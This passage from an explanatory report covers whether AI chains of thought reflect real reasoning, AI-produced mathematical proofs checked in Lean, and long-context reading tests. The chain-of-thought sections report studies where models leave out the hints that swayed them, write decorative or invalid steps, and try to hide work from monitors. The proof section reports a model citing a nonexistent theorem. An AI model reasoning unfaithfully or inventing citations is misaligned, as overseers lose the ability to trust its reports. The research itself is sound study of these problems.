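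Later work strengthened the finding. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) showed that the model encodes the board more simply than Li and colleagues had thought, with each square marked as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the work with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy.

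But a model may represent the board and still use that representation only for the task it was trained on. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gave trained models small new tasks and looked at how they generalised. Two different sequences of moves can lead to the same Othello board, and a model that relies on the board should treat them alike. The models tended instead to group positions by which moves were legal next. In another test, a model learned to predict the orbits of planets very accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen. When Vafa and colleagues then trained it to give the forces on the planets, its answers implied a nonsensical law of gravity instead of Newton's, and a different one for each sample of data.

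The third premise therefore seems too strong, because form alone can reveal a lot about whatever produced it. Othello is a favourable case, though, because the moves completely determine the board, whereas no number of messages about coconuts determines what a coconut is. The first premise still holds for anyone who accepts its definition of meaning, since the Othello model cannot connect its board to a wooden one.

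### What the argument implies about accuracy

Even if Bender and Koller are right that models don't understand, it doesn't follow that the models' answers are wrong. Bender and Koller discuss programs that learn to translate without ever seeing a text paired with its translation. If these became as accurate as ordinary translation programs, they say, that would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. Understanding in their sense is separate from performance, so no test score could prove that a model has it or lacks it.

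They did predict, however, that performance would fall short. People constantly talk about new things, so the octopus would need to memorise infinitely many replies and would eventually reveal that it didn't understand. When they gave the bear emergency to GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, it replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Their prediction no longer holds, since models now prove new theorems. But a model working from text still can't know what the text leaves out. It may give sensible general advice about sticks and bears without knowing that these sticks are rotten. It can report what a contract says about "the site" without knowing that the parties had walked round a different field.

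Bender and Koller observe that when the octopus's vague praise satisfies A, A is the one making sense of it, because A assumes that a person with intentions sent it. Readers may do the same with anything a model writes, including a chain of thought.

### Dots in place of reasoning

A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects how the model reached its answer. It can be unfaithful because the written steps have no effect on the answer, because they help for a reason unrelated to their content, or because they leave out something important.

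Written steps can help a model reach the right answer even when they have no meaning, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*. They trained a very small model, with 34 million parameters, to decide whether a list of numbers contains three whose sum ends in zero, such as 3, 8 and 9, which add up to 20. The real task used rows of digits and applied this rule to each column. The model failed on longer lists if it had to answer at once, but it was right every time when it could first produce a string of dots.

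The dots work because a language model performs a fixed amount of calculation at each token. Each extra dot lets the model calculate something else about the question, such as the sum of one pair of numbers, and later tokens can use the results. But a written number can carry a result back to the start of the next round of calculation, and a dot can't, because it is the same whatever the model has calculated there. Dots therefore help with work that splits into pieces the model can do side by side, but they should not help much when each step needs the result of the last, such as tracking a ball under three cups through a long series of swaps.

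Pfau and colleagues could only teach models to use dots with specially designed examples, and the commercial models of 2023, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, gained nothing from them. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) found that two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, benefit from dots without special training. One task was to solve a short chain of equations, such as "If ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, what is 3da − 79?" (The answer is 164, by way of 102, 81 and 243.) Dots or similar filler between question and answer raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2's from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a newer reasoning model, went from 31% to 46% with its written reasoning switched off. The gains were smaller on sums that combined two remembered facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon.

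Brauer and colleagues also recovered the intermediate values from the models' internal activity at the dots 82–94% of the time, using another language model to interpret the results. They then replaced the stored activity at the dots for one set of equations with the activity from another set. This changed the answer in about 35% of 409 cases, so the model was using the information stored there, but it gave the other problem's answer in only 6% of cases.

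The same experiments contain some of the best evidence in favour of written reasoning. When DeepSeek V3 wrote out its steps for the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal activity just before the model wrote it down, so on this task, at least, the text matched the calculation. The dots show that a model can do some reasoning without writing it down, but not that its written reasoning misrepresents how it reached its answer.

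### Swapped, deleted and inserted steps

Kambhampati's research group went further and trained models on reasoning that was false. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, used mazes on a grid of 30 by 30 squares, which a standard search algorithm called A* can solve. A* always explores the square n with the lowest value of

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the distance already travelled from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the distance left to the goal. The record of squares it explores is a chain of thought that software can check line by line, which nobody can do with pages of ordinary English. The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its A* record and the correct path. For other models they shuffled the records, so that each maze came with the record of a different maze.

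| Training mazes | Test mazes | Correct paths, true records | Correct paths, swapped records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Same kind | 79.9% | 83.3% |
| Without loops | Caves | 0% | 11.7% |
| Randomly placed walls | Same kind | 56.2% | 89.1% |
| Randomly placed walls | Caves | 62.1% | 95.4% |

A model trained on the loop-free mazes without records found only 10% of the paths. Producing a record therefore helped, even when the record was about the wrong maze. Mixing true and swapped records worked less well than using either kind alone. Valmeekam and colleagues infer that the records' consistency matters more than their truth. The records may give the model a regular pattern to build on.

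After reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths, the model trained on true records of mazes with random walls rose from 56% to 89% correct, but the share of its correct paths that came with a fully valid record fell from 81% to 43%. One illegal step makes a record invalid, so a record counted as invalid could be mostly sound. Still, this result shows directly that rewarding correct answers need not produce correct reasoning, and developers train reasoning models in much the same way.

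Unlike commercial models, these models learned from the start to produce irrelevant written steps. The experiment shows that steps can help without being true, but not how often that happens in models trained on human writing. Valmeekam and colleagues got largely similar results when they further trained an existing model with 8 billion parameters, but that model is still small.

Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, studied ordinary chains of thought from eleven open models, the largest with 1.1 trillion parameters. They slightly changed the numbers in one step, made the model answer immediately, and measured how much its confidence in its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too, then averaged the two effects to score the step. For example, if changing a step lowers the model's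 confidence from 96% to 95% when the earlier steps are intact, and from 60% to 11% when they are changed, the effects are 0.01 and 0.49 and the step scores 0.25. This score reflects a step that the model could use even though the earlier steps made it unnecessary.

Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. They tested three models from 2026 on a standard set of mathematics problems. Nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. Deleting the lower-scoring half of the steps left accuracy largely unchanged, but deleting the highest-scoring steps soon ruined it.

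"Decorative" is a slightly unfair word. When a person adds up a bill twice and gets the same total, the second sum changes nothing, but we don't call it fake. Still, a reader who is reassured by seeing a model check its work should know that the check may have had no bearing on the answer.

Written reasoning steps affect a model's answers, so inserting bad ones does a lot of harm. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) inserted unhelpful passages, such as one about photosynthesis in the middle of a polynomial problem, into the reasoning of open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. When asked separately, the models could usually identify such a passage as irrelevant. But when it appeared in their own reasoning, they tended to continue with it, and their accuracy fell sharply. Short irrelevant passages derailed larger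 models more easily than smaller ones.

Giving a model correct steps doesn't reliably lead it to the correct answer. Cuesta-Ramirez, Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models are not thinking straight*, inserted the full correct solution into the reasoning of three open models on competition problems. The models often kept reasoning for thousands more tokens and sometimes abandoned the solution. This was a small study of 2024 exam questions, but together with Yang and colleagues' results, it suggests that the written steps influence a model's answer even though the model doesn't reliably judge whether those steps are sound.

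### Hints and a sum

Even steps that do affect the answer may omit the real reason for it. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* by asking models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favours a certain option. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its chain of thought mentioned the hint. It did in about 25% of these cases for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Brauer and colleagues note that the rate was often below 20% in some settings and much higher in others.

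*Lie to Me* (2026) reports higher rates for a range of open models, with a Claude model judging whether each chain of thought acknowledged the hint. Averages over five kinds of hint ran from 39.8% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 74.6% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 scored 66.6%, far above its 39% in Anthropic's experiment, so the rate evidently depends heavily on the hints and the judge. The kind of hint mattered as much as the model. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96.4% of the hints that exposed how the answer would be graded, but only 24.2% of those that invited it to agree with someone. This is a problem for reviewers, because a user who reveals a preferred conclusion is giving the model the second kind of hint.

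Anthropic has also compared a model's account of a calculation with the calculation itself. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced parts of the model with a more readable approximation and tracked how its internal features affected one another. One process estimated the rough size of the total, while a parallel one worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9, carry the one, and then add the tens.

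The model gave this explanation after its answer, so it differs from a chain of thought written beforehand. People are not very good at explaining their own thinking either. Most of us can't say how we recognise a face, and the American judge Richard Posner made a similar point about the reasons judges give for their decisions. The example is useful because the explanation is a false account of how the model did the calculation but a sound proof that 36 + 59 = 95. Tracing of this kind is laborious, and Cuesta-Ramirez and colleagues point out that researchers have had difficulty extending it to larger models, so nobody can yet do it for every answer.

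### Approximate retrieval or human-like reasoning

Kambhampati has an explanation for these results, which Quanta Magazine sets out. A reasoning model, he suggests, does "approximate retrieval", something between matching patterns and reasoning but closer to matching. Its training has included enormous numbers of worked solutions. The chain of thought loads the context window with text that makes a suitable continuation more likely, as a person might mumble words to jog their memory. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, put the idea more formally. For a task T there may be some additional text A such that

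P(model solves T given T + A) > P(model solves T given T alone)

and training teaches the model to produce such an A. Nothing in this requires A to be true, or even to be language.

The account explains why dots and swapped records can work, and why models have improved most in mathematics and programming, where a checker can pick out the continuations that succeed. It also fits DeepSeek's experience with R1. An early version mixed English and Chinese, and its accuracy fell when the company retrained it to write readable English. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that he doubts reinforcement learning gives models any incentive to write faithful chains of thought.

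Bubeck, of OpenAI, holds that the model reasons as a human would. His best evidence is what models achieve. In May 2026 a general-purpose OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in geometry. Bubeck says it used its own chain of thought, without a proof checker to guide it. It could not have retrieved the proof, because no one had written it. His side can also point out that human reasoning is full of false starts and influences that people don't notice, so an imperfect record of reasoning hardly proves that none took place.

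Neither account fully fits the evidence. A new proof is hard to explain as retrieval. Kambhampati does say that models stitch pieces together, but much human mathematics could also be described as stitching known pieces into a valid new argument. The hidden work that Brauer and colleagues read from the dots also looks like calculation, since it included intermediate values that the model had to compute from the question. And when a task is long and sequential, the words matter more than mumbling would suggest, as the running-total experiment showed.

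Bubeck's account doesn't easily explain the hints, or a chain of thought in which a third of the steps do nothing. The published reasoning behind the geometry proof also supports him less than it seems to, because OpenAI released a summary that two human experts had rewritten with the help of another model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all withhold their reasoning models' raw chains of thought, so outsiders can't delete or corrupt steps to see whether the answer changes.

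For that reason, much of the evidence comes from open models, and the most striking results on swapped records come from tiny ones. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that such findings may not apply to the latest commercial systems. But the work on dots and decorative steps extends to open models with a trillion parameters, so size alone does not solve the problem.

The written steps probably matter more for some problems than for others. A model that can settle a question in a single pass can write almost anything beforehand, so the text may contribute little to the answer. But when a question needs a long series of dependent results, the model has to record them in its chain of thought. Emmons and colleagues, as summarised by Brauer and colleagues, make a similar distinction, arguing that models struggle to hide what they are doing from a monitor when the task can't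 be done without written steps.

### What a plausible explanation is worth

A convincing explanation is evidence that an answer is right only to the extent that right answers come with convincing explanations more often than wrong ones do. As an invented example, suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and its explanation sounds plausible for 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The odds that an answer is right start at 9 to 1, and a plausible explanation multiplies them by 95/80, to about 10.7 to 1. This raises the probability from 90% to 91%. If a reviewer instead checks every step, and 95% of right answers pass but only 5% of wrong ones do, passing raises the odds to 171 to 1, a probability of more than 99%. Models are trained to write fluently whether or not they are right, so there is a real danger that a plausible explanation will add little evidence, as in the first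 case.

People give too much weight to plausible reasoning. Kambhampati and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants who could not check a model's answers saw them alone, with the model's reasoning, or with a summary of it. The reasoning made participants trust both right and wrong answers more, so they accepted more wrong ones. In related studies by the same group, the reasoning that people found clearest was not the kind that most improved a model's accuracy when used for training.

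Kambhampati and colleagues advise checking the solution and disregarding the reasoning, which is good advice where a direct check exists. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute compared reasoning models with AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which scientists find useful although nobody knows what associations it relies on. A laboratory can check AlphaFold's prediction by measuring the protein.

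The advice goes too far when an argument is the only way to check the answer. A reader can follow a proof or a calculation and accept the conclusion because the steps support it. Whether the model actually got there that way doesn't matter, as it didn't for 36 + 59. But the reader has to check the steps, not just find them familiar. A mistake in the steps is a reason to check the answer more carefully, but it doesn't prove the answer wrong, since models quite often reach right answers after a wrong step.

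Faithfulness matters most for judgements that can't be settled by calculation. If a model recommends rejecting an application for a flood grant and gives three sensible reasons, the reviewer can check that each is true and still not know whether they led to the recommendation. The official who wrote the prompt may have mentioned that the budget was nearly spent, and that may have influenced the model. Asking the model about this would only produce another explanation, which might also be unfaithful. A better test, like the one the researchers ran with their hints, is to remove the remark, run the request several more times, and see whether the recommendation changes.

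## Mathematical proofs found by AI

Doubts about a model's chain of thought matter less in mathematics than in almost any other field, but a person or a program has to check the proof. Since 2025, AI systems have moved from problems set for school pupils to questions that had been open for more than a century. They can now produce proofs faster than mathematicians can read them.

### From the Olympiad to the Riemann hypothesis

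In 2025 reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a school competition with hard problems whose solutions are already known. Quanta Magazine also reports that Google DeepMind and the mathematician Terence Tao used AI to rediscover or improve solutions to 67 research problems. In May 2026 OpenAI's model solved the unit distance problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's conjecture that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Math Scholar's *Mathematicians address artificial intelligence* (2026) dates the conjecture to 1946.

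On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. This was one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In a post of 20 November, *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao ranked three more results by how well "digested" they were. The top result was a readable proof by Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Matei Coiculescu that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity, can break down in a similar way. Alpöge and Buckmaster had also proved a stronger result about Navier–Stokes, again with heavy use of AI.

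The third was the generalised Riemann hypothesis. Its special cases include the original Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. According to Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems*, Alpöge and Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is 17 million lines of computer code, which Alpöge released with a four-page explanation.

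### Errors in prose proofs

Mathematicians normally write proofs in prose and symbols, and other experts decide whether to accept them. First Proof, a project run by research mathematicians, tests how well models meet this standard. Its organisers collect problems that mathematicians have solved but not published, so that no model can look up the answers. After the first round, in February 2026, the organiser Mohammed Abouzaid told Scientific American that the results had been difficult to check (*As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*). The models used technical terms fluently but made mistakes that no human who understood those terms would make.

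The second round had formal refereeing. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of four systems on ten problems, with up to 24 hours for each system and no human help. One system was OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro with a single prompt. The other three were programs, built by academic teams, that called publicly available models many times. About 30 experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written each one, and at least two experts read each solution. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or if its faults were so easy to repair that nobody would need to check the repair.

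| System | Passed | Needed major revisions | Rejected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil (ETH Zurich and Aarhus) | 6 | 1 | 2 | $3,186 |
| Moonshot (UCLA) | 5 | 1 | 4 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 | 1 | 4 | $117 |
| Momus (Princeton) | 1 | 0 | 9 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil has only nine results because of a technical fault, and faults also disrupted Momus. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. For a problem about random fluctuations, ProofCouncil found a new argument that proved slightly more than the corresponding step of the human solution.

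Castelvecchi (2026) reported the results for Nature in *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test*. The title is a little unfair to the models, because the test was designed to include only problems that a human had solved, in some cases over several months, and that several leading models had failed to solve in preliminary tests. All four systems also used models available in May, which newer ones have since surpassed.

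The referees' reports are more useful than the scores because they record how the proofs went wrong. ChatGPT's solution to a geometry problem cited a nonexistent theorem, which it attributed to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was almost exactly what the model had to prove, so the rest of the proof was easy. In a probability problem, Moonshot's proof depended on a lemma (a preliminary result) that the referees disproved with a counterexample. ProofCouncil cited two papers for a key fact about geometric structures called matroids, but one proved only a special case and the other was irrelevant. The referees thought the fact was probably true, spent a long time looking for a proof, and debated whether to reject the solution or ask for major revisions.

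The hardest error to spot was in ChatGPT's solution to the problem about random fluctuations. Its main step needed a property to hold everywhere, but the theorem it cited guarantees the property only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions. For example, a number picked at random between 0 and 1 is almost certain not to be exactly one half, but the property could still fail there. Abouzaid and colleagues say that a non-expert would find this mistake hard to isolate.

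They also report that the solutions often gave routine steps in great detail and difficult ones in too little, sometimes with only a reference to "standard arguments". A reader who samples a few pages and finds them careful could easily be misled, because the error is most likely to be in the few pages where the model left out detail.

Some faults concerned attribution rather than correctness. Three systems solved a problem about Möbius bands by adapting a published proof by Richard Schwartz. Two of them did not cite it, and one of those two followed it line by line in places and used the same labels. The referees accepted the mathematics but noted that a journal would probably have rejected one of these papers for lack of attribution.

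### How a proof checker works

A proof checker removes the need to trust the author, or the referees, about whether each step follows. Somebody first writes the theorem in a formal language, in which every symbol has one exact meaning. A person or a model then writes a proof in the same language, and a program tests every inference in it. In Lean, the most widely used checker in recent AI mathematics, a proof that the sum of two even numbers is even can look like this:

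```
theorem sum_even (m n a b : Nat) (hm : m = 2 * a) (hn : n = 2 * b) :
    ∃ c, m + n = 2 * c :=
  ⟨a + b, by rw [hm, hn, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The first two lines are the formal statement, which means that if m is twice a and n is twice b, where all four are whole numbers from zero upwards, then m + n is twice some number c. The last line is the proof. It sets c to a + b, replaces m with 2a and n with 2b, and uses the rule that 2(a + b) = 2a + 2b.

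Lean expands these instructions into a complete chain of elementary inferences and passes it to a small program called the kernel. The kernel checks that a + b is the right kind of object, that the rule for multiplying out brackets is already a theorem, and that each expression has the form the rule requires. If the proof had used a × b instead, the two sides would not match and Lean would reject it. Once the kernel accepts the proof, the theorem holds for every pair of even numbers.

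The kernel checks a proof the same way whatever its source. The computer scientist Martin Kleppmann points out in *Prediction* (2025) that a model's hallucinations do no harm here, because the checker rejects an invalid proof and the model has to try again. Training can also use the checker's verdicts, which fits Kambhampati's view of why models improve most in checkable fields. Lean would have exposed ChatGPT's imaginary theorem by requiring a proof of it or listing it as an extra assumption. The kernel could have a bug, but it is small enough for people to inspect, and according to slides from Lean (2026), running independently written kernels on the same proofs exposes bugs that none would catch alone.

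Formal proofs are long because they can't rely on what the reader already knows. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took 129 pages and relied on a great deal of earlier mathematics. TechRadar's *Anthropic 'formalizes' Fermat's Last Theorem like never before using Claude* reports that Claude wrote the proof out in full in 11 days, using 13 million lines of Lean and about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London confirmed that the result assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

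### A correct proof of the wrong statement

The kernel checks that a proof establishes its formal statement. It has no way of checking that the statement means what people intended. Goldbach's conjecture, for example, is that every even number n above 2 is the sum of two primes. Here are two attempts to express this for a given n:

- There are numbers p and q such that p and q are prime **and** p + q = n.
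- There are numbers p and q such that **if** p and q are prime, **then** p + q = n.

Only the first version is correct. In formal logic, an if–then statement is true whenever its first part is false. Choosing p = q = 4 therefore proves the second version. Four isn't prime, so the first part is false and the statement is true for every n, including 100. Lean would correctly accept this proof, but the theorem is unrelated to Goldbach's conjecture.

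People therefore have to read the formal statement and the definitions it uses. This is usually far less work than reading the proof, and the work doesn't grow with the proof's length, but the reader must know both the mathematics and the formal language. Models can also help write the statements. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Agentic Proving for Program Verification*, found that Claude wrote "arguably valid" formal specifications for 98.8% of the problems in a set of programming tasks. The qualification is appropriate because a specification is valid only in relation to what somebody wanted.

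Even a well-chosen statement can stop matching the thing it describes. Anthropic's FlashProve is a prototype that produces cryptographic evidence that a particular model wrote a particular reply. Its developers used Lean to prove that the method is sound, but the method exists as a paper, a Lean version and a program that runs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the developers do not promise that the three match, so someone has to compare them by hand.

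### Which Navier–Stokes problem?

The Navier–Stokes equations show how much can depend on the choice of statement. They apply Newton's second law to a fluid. If its density is constant, they are

∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u = −∇p + νΔu + f  and  ∇ · u = 0

Here u is the fluid's velocity at each place and time, p is the pressure, ν is the viscosity and f is any outside force, such as stirring. The left side of the first equation is the acceleration of the fluid, and the right side adds up the pressure, the internal friction and the outside force. The second equation means that the fluid can't be compressed. The question is whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", meaning that its speed somewhere grows without limit in a finite time. A real fluid can't move infinitely fast, so the equations would fail to describe one if a flow blew up.

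Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* describes the Navier–Stokes problem as a yes-or-no question, which is nearly right. The official prize problem, which the mathematician Charles Fefferman wrote for the Clay Institute, lists four statements and requires a proof of any one of them.

| Version | Space | Outside force | What must be proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Infinite | None | Every smooth start leads to a flow that stays smooth for ever |
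| B | A box that repeats in all directions | None | The same |
| C | Infinite | Smooth | For some smooth start and force, no flow stays smooth for ever |
| D | A box that repeats in all directions | Smooth | The same |

Statements A and C could both be true, because fluids might always stay smooth without an outside force and still break down under a carefully chosen one. One person could then win the prize by proving A and another by proving C.

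The word "smooth" in the third column is essential. Without it, C would be trivial. Choose any incompressible flow whose speed grows without limit, and define the force as whatever makes the two sides of the equation equal:

f = ∂u/∂t + (u · ∇)u + ∇p − νΔu

This flow then satisfies the equation automatically, but the force will normally become infinite along with the speed. Version C rules this out by requiring the force to stay smooth, even at the moment of blowup, and to die away at great distances. If a Lean statement omitted that requirement, a model could prove it in a few lines and the kernel would accept the proof.

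OpenAI proved both C and D. Its paper, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), describes a fluid that starts at rest and forms a vortex, which spirals inwards and stretches out like spaghetti. Near the blowup, the terms on the right of the formula for f become enormous but cancel so precisely that the force remains smooth. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof 88 hours after the first ones started, and writing and checking the Lean version took another 17 hours.

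Comparing the result with the prize problem still takes some expertise. The abstract of OpenAI's *Finite time blowup for Navier–Stokes* describes a solution whose speed becomes unbounded while its energy stays bounded. Version C requires that no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts forever. To derive the second statement from the first, a mathematician has to show that any such solution with the same start and force would match the one in the paper until the blowup.

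People also made choices during the search. OpenAI's staff gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, and also set easier problems. When the agents found a blowup in the Euler equations without an outside force, the staff judged that Navier–Stokes had become the most promising problem and moved agents to it. The idea of using a force came from earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. As Tao (2026) explains, their method adds small, rapid ripples to a flow one after another, and the larger motion amplifies each ripple until it takes over. Alpöge and Buckmaster had extended this method to smooth forces for the Euler equations, and announced their result just before OpenAI announced its own. They have questioned whether OpenAI's proof drew on their work, which OpenAI denies. A proof checker can't settle this dispute, because a formal proof doesn't record where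 its ideas came from.

OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* takes this as a sign that the company doubted whether a result with an outside force met the prize's criteria. That inference seems weak, because the official problem explicitly permits a force in statements C and D, and a company in a dispute over credit has other reasons not to ask for a million dollars.

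The Next Web is right, though, that the force matters, because many people who ask whether fluids can blow up want to know what a fluid does by itself. The proof that Alpöge and Buckmaster released in November answers that question, since their blowup needs no outside force. In infinite space, such a result proves C, because a force of zero is smooth, and also disproves A. Lean can confirm that each theorem follows from the axioms, but mathematicians had to decide which of the two they cared about more.

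### 123 software libraries

The same method can establish facts about computer programs. In October 2026 Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source software libraries, which are collections of code that other programs use. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* (Hidden errors in software), Claude started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library vast numbers of inputs to see whether any crash it, and turned these into formal specifications. It then wrote proofs that the libraries would not crash at 239 entry points, and the proof checker Rocq tested the proofs.

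Fuzz testing can find crashes but can't show that there are none, because it can't try every input. Even a ten-byte input has 2^80 possible values, which would take about 38 million years to test at a billion per second. A proof covers all of them. Claude found hundreds of bugs that ordinary testing had missed for years, including one in an image decoder that appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. When it found a bug, it fixed the code and wrote a new proof.

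The guarantee is narrower than "123 libraries are safe". Each proof covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its specification:

- **The property.** The proofs rule out certain crashes caused by misuse of memory. An image decoder could still turn every picture upside down.
- **The inputs.** They cover every input up to a set size, and no larger ones.
- **The code.** They apply to the test programs built from each library. A function that the test never calls has no guarantee.
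- **The machine.** They apply to compiled code for one family of processors, RISC-V. The same library compiled for the chip in an ordinary laptop consists of different instructions.
- **The surroundings.** The programs do one thing at a time, include all the code they need, and run on a mathematical model of the Linux operating system. If real Linux behaves differently from the model, the proof may not apply.

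Working from compiled code does have an advantage, because nobody has to trust the compiler to translate the program correctly. Starting from fuzz tests was also sensible, since the libraries' developers had already decided that these were the places where a crash would matter. But anyone who wants to rely on a verified library has to check whether their own use of it falls within these limits.

### Authors who have to explain

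Mathematicians can be certain that a proof is correct and still learn little from it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University told the Associated Press that the computer checks proofs much more strictly than he does, so a proof that passes will very probably satisfy him. However, he did not yet understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true and said he would have to work to understand it. Alpöge admitted to presenting a complete argument before mastering the mathematics around it. In AFP's *What AI means for the fate of mathematics* (2026), Tao counts "lessons learned, insights gained, collaborations formed" among the things lost when a problem is solved this way.

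The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for its 2027 meeting to have a video in which an author explains it. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes this requirement to AI, which has made it much easier to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem, the field or why anyone cares. It adds that people who write such papers could probably not answer questions at the conference, which is partly meant to let researchers learn from one another.

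The organisers also worried that authors who don't know the field's standards would send in many mediocre papers, and that the committee would have too many papers to discuss properly. The previous two meetings each drew about 800 submissions, and the organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 for 2027. STOC's public list shows 1,665, even though no author may appear on more than five. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, so that people have to stand behind their work. Authors and reviewers may use language models but must disclose it, and reviewers are expected to form their own judgement.

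According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one listed author presenting the work in person. AI may help with the slides but may not give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This is hard to reconcile with the organisers' assurance that they are still mainly evaluating the paper, and it could penalise a nervous speaker with a good theorem. A recorded talk is also a fairly weak test of understanding, because an author can rehearse an explanation that a model wrote and nobody can ask questions. The organisers call the rules experiments and plan to revise them once they see what works.

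## Reading and summarising long documents

No program can check even a one-page summary of a council report the way Lean can check a proof with millions of lines. A good summary must agree with the original and keep what matters to its reader, and neither requirement can be stated in a formal language. Anyone who wants to be sure of a summary has to read the original, which the summary was meant to spare them. Researchers therefore estimate how well models read by setting questions whose answers they already know, or by asking experts to mark samples of real answers.

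Many leading models have context windows of about a million tokens, very roughly 750,000 English words, and a few accept several times as much. A model that accepts a text that long may still use it poorly.

### Finding one sentence

The best-known reading test is the needle in a haystack. The tester hides an unrelated sentence in a long text, such as "The caretaker keeps the spare key in a blue teapot" in 300 pages of business essays, and then asks where the caretaker keeps the spare key. Leading models had near-perfect scores on such tests by 2025. But the question repeats words from the sentence, and nothing else in the text concerns caretakers. Roig (2025) points out in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* that a planted sentence is easier to find because it doesn't fit the surrounding text.

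For *Context Rot* (2025), Chroma ran harder versions of the test on 18 models, including GPT-4.1 and several from the Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 families. It kept each question and answer the same but varied the length of the surrounding text and the answer's position in it, using eight lengths and eleven positions. Scores fell as the text grew. The better models had answered the same questions well in short texts, so the questions were not too hard for them. The answer's position made no notable difference.

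As texts got longer, scores fell faster when the question and the answer used different words. In an extreme example from an earlier test called NoLiMa, the question is which character has been to Helsinki, and the only clue in the text is that Yuki lives next to the Kiasma museum. A model has to know that Kiasma is in Helsinki, so a wrong answer could come from poor reading or from not knowing where the museum is. To study wording more directly, Chroma wrote eight possible answers to each question, some much closer to its wording than others. The better models found even the least similar answers in short texts but began to miss them in long ones.

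Chroma also added distractors, which are passages that resemble the answer without being it. One question was about the best writing advice the author had received from a college classmate, and the answer was to write every week. The distractors were a professor's advice to write every day, the classmate's worst advice, a high school classmate's tip, and a tip the author no longer believed. One distractor lowered accuracy, all four lowered it further, and the drop was larger in longer texts. Claude models tended to reply that they could find no answer, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong one.

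Real documents contain many distractors. An annual report lists last year's figures beside this year's, and a lease may state one rent in its main text and a different one in an amendment. Chroma makes search software for AI applications, so it has a commercial interest in showing that long contexts work badly. All the models it tested are also now old, but its experiments are still a good guide to what a reading test should include.

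### When every sentence matters

In all of these tests, the model can ignore almost everything in the text. Moon and Lim (2025), in *NeedleChain*, wrote texts in which it can ignore nothing. Each one is a chain of statements about wages, like this short example:

- Ana received $320 last week.
- Ben earns twice as much as Ana.
- Carla earns half as much as Ben.
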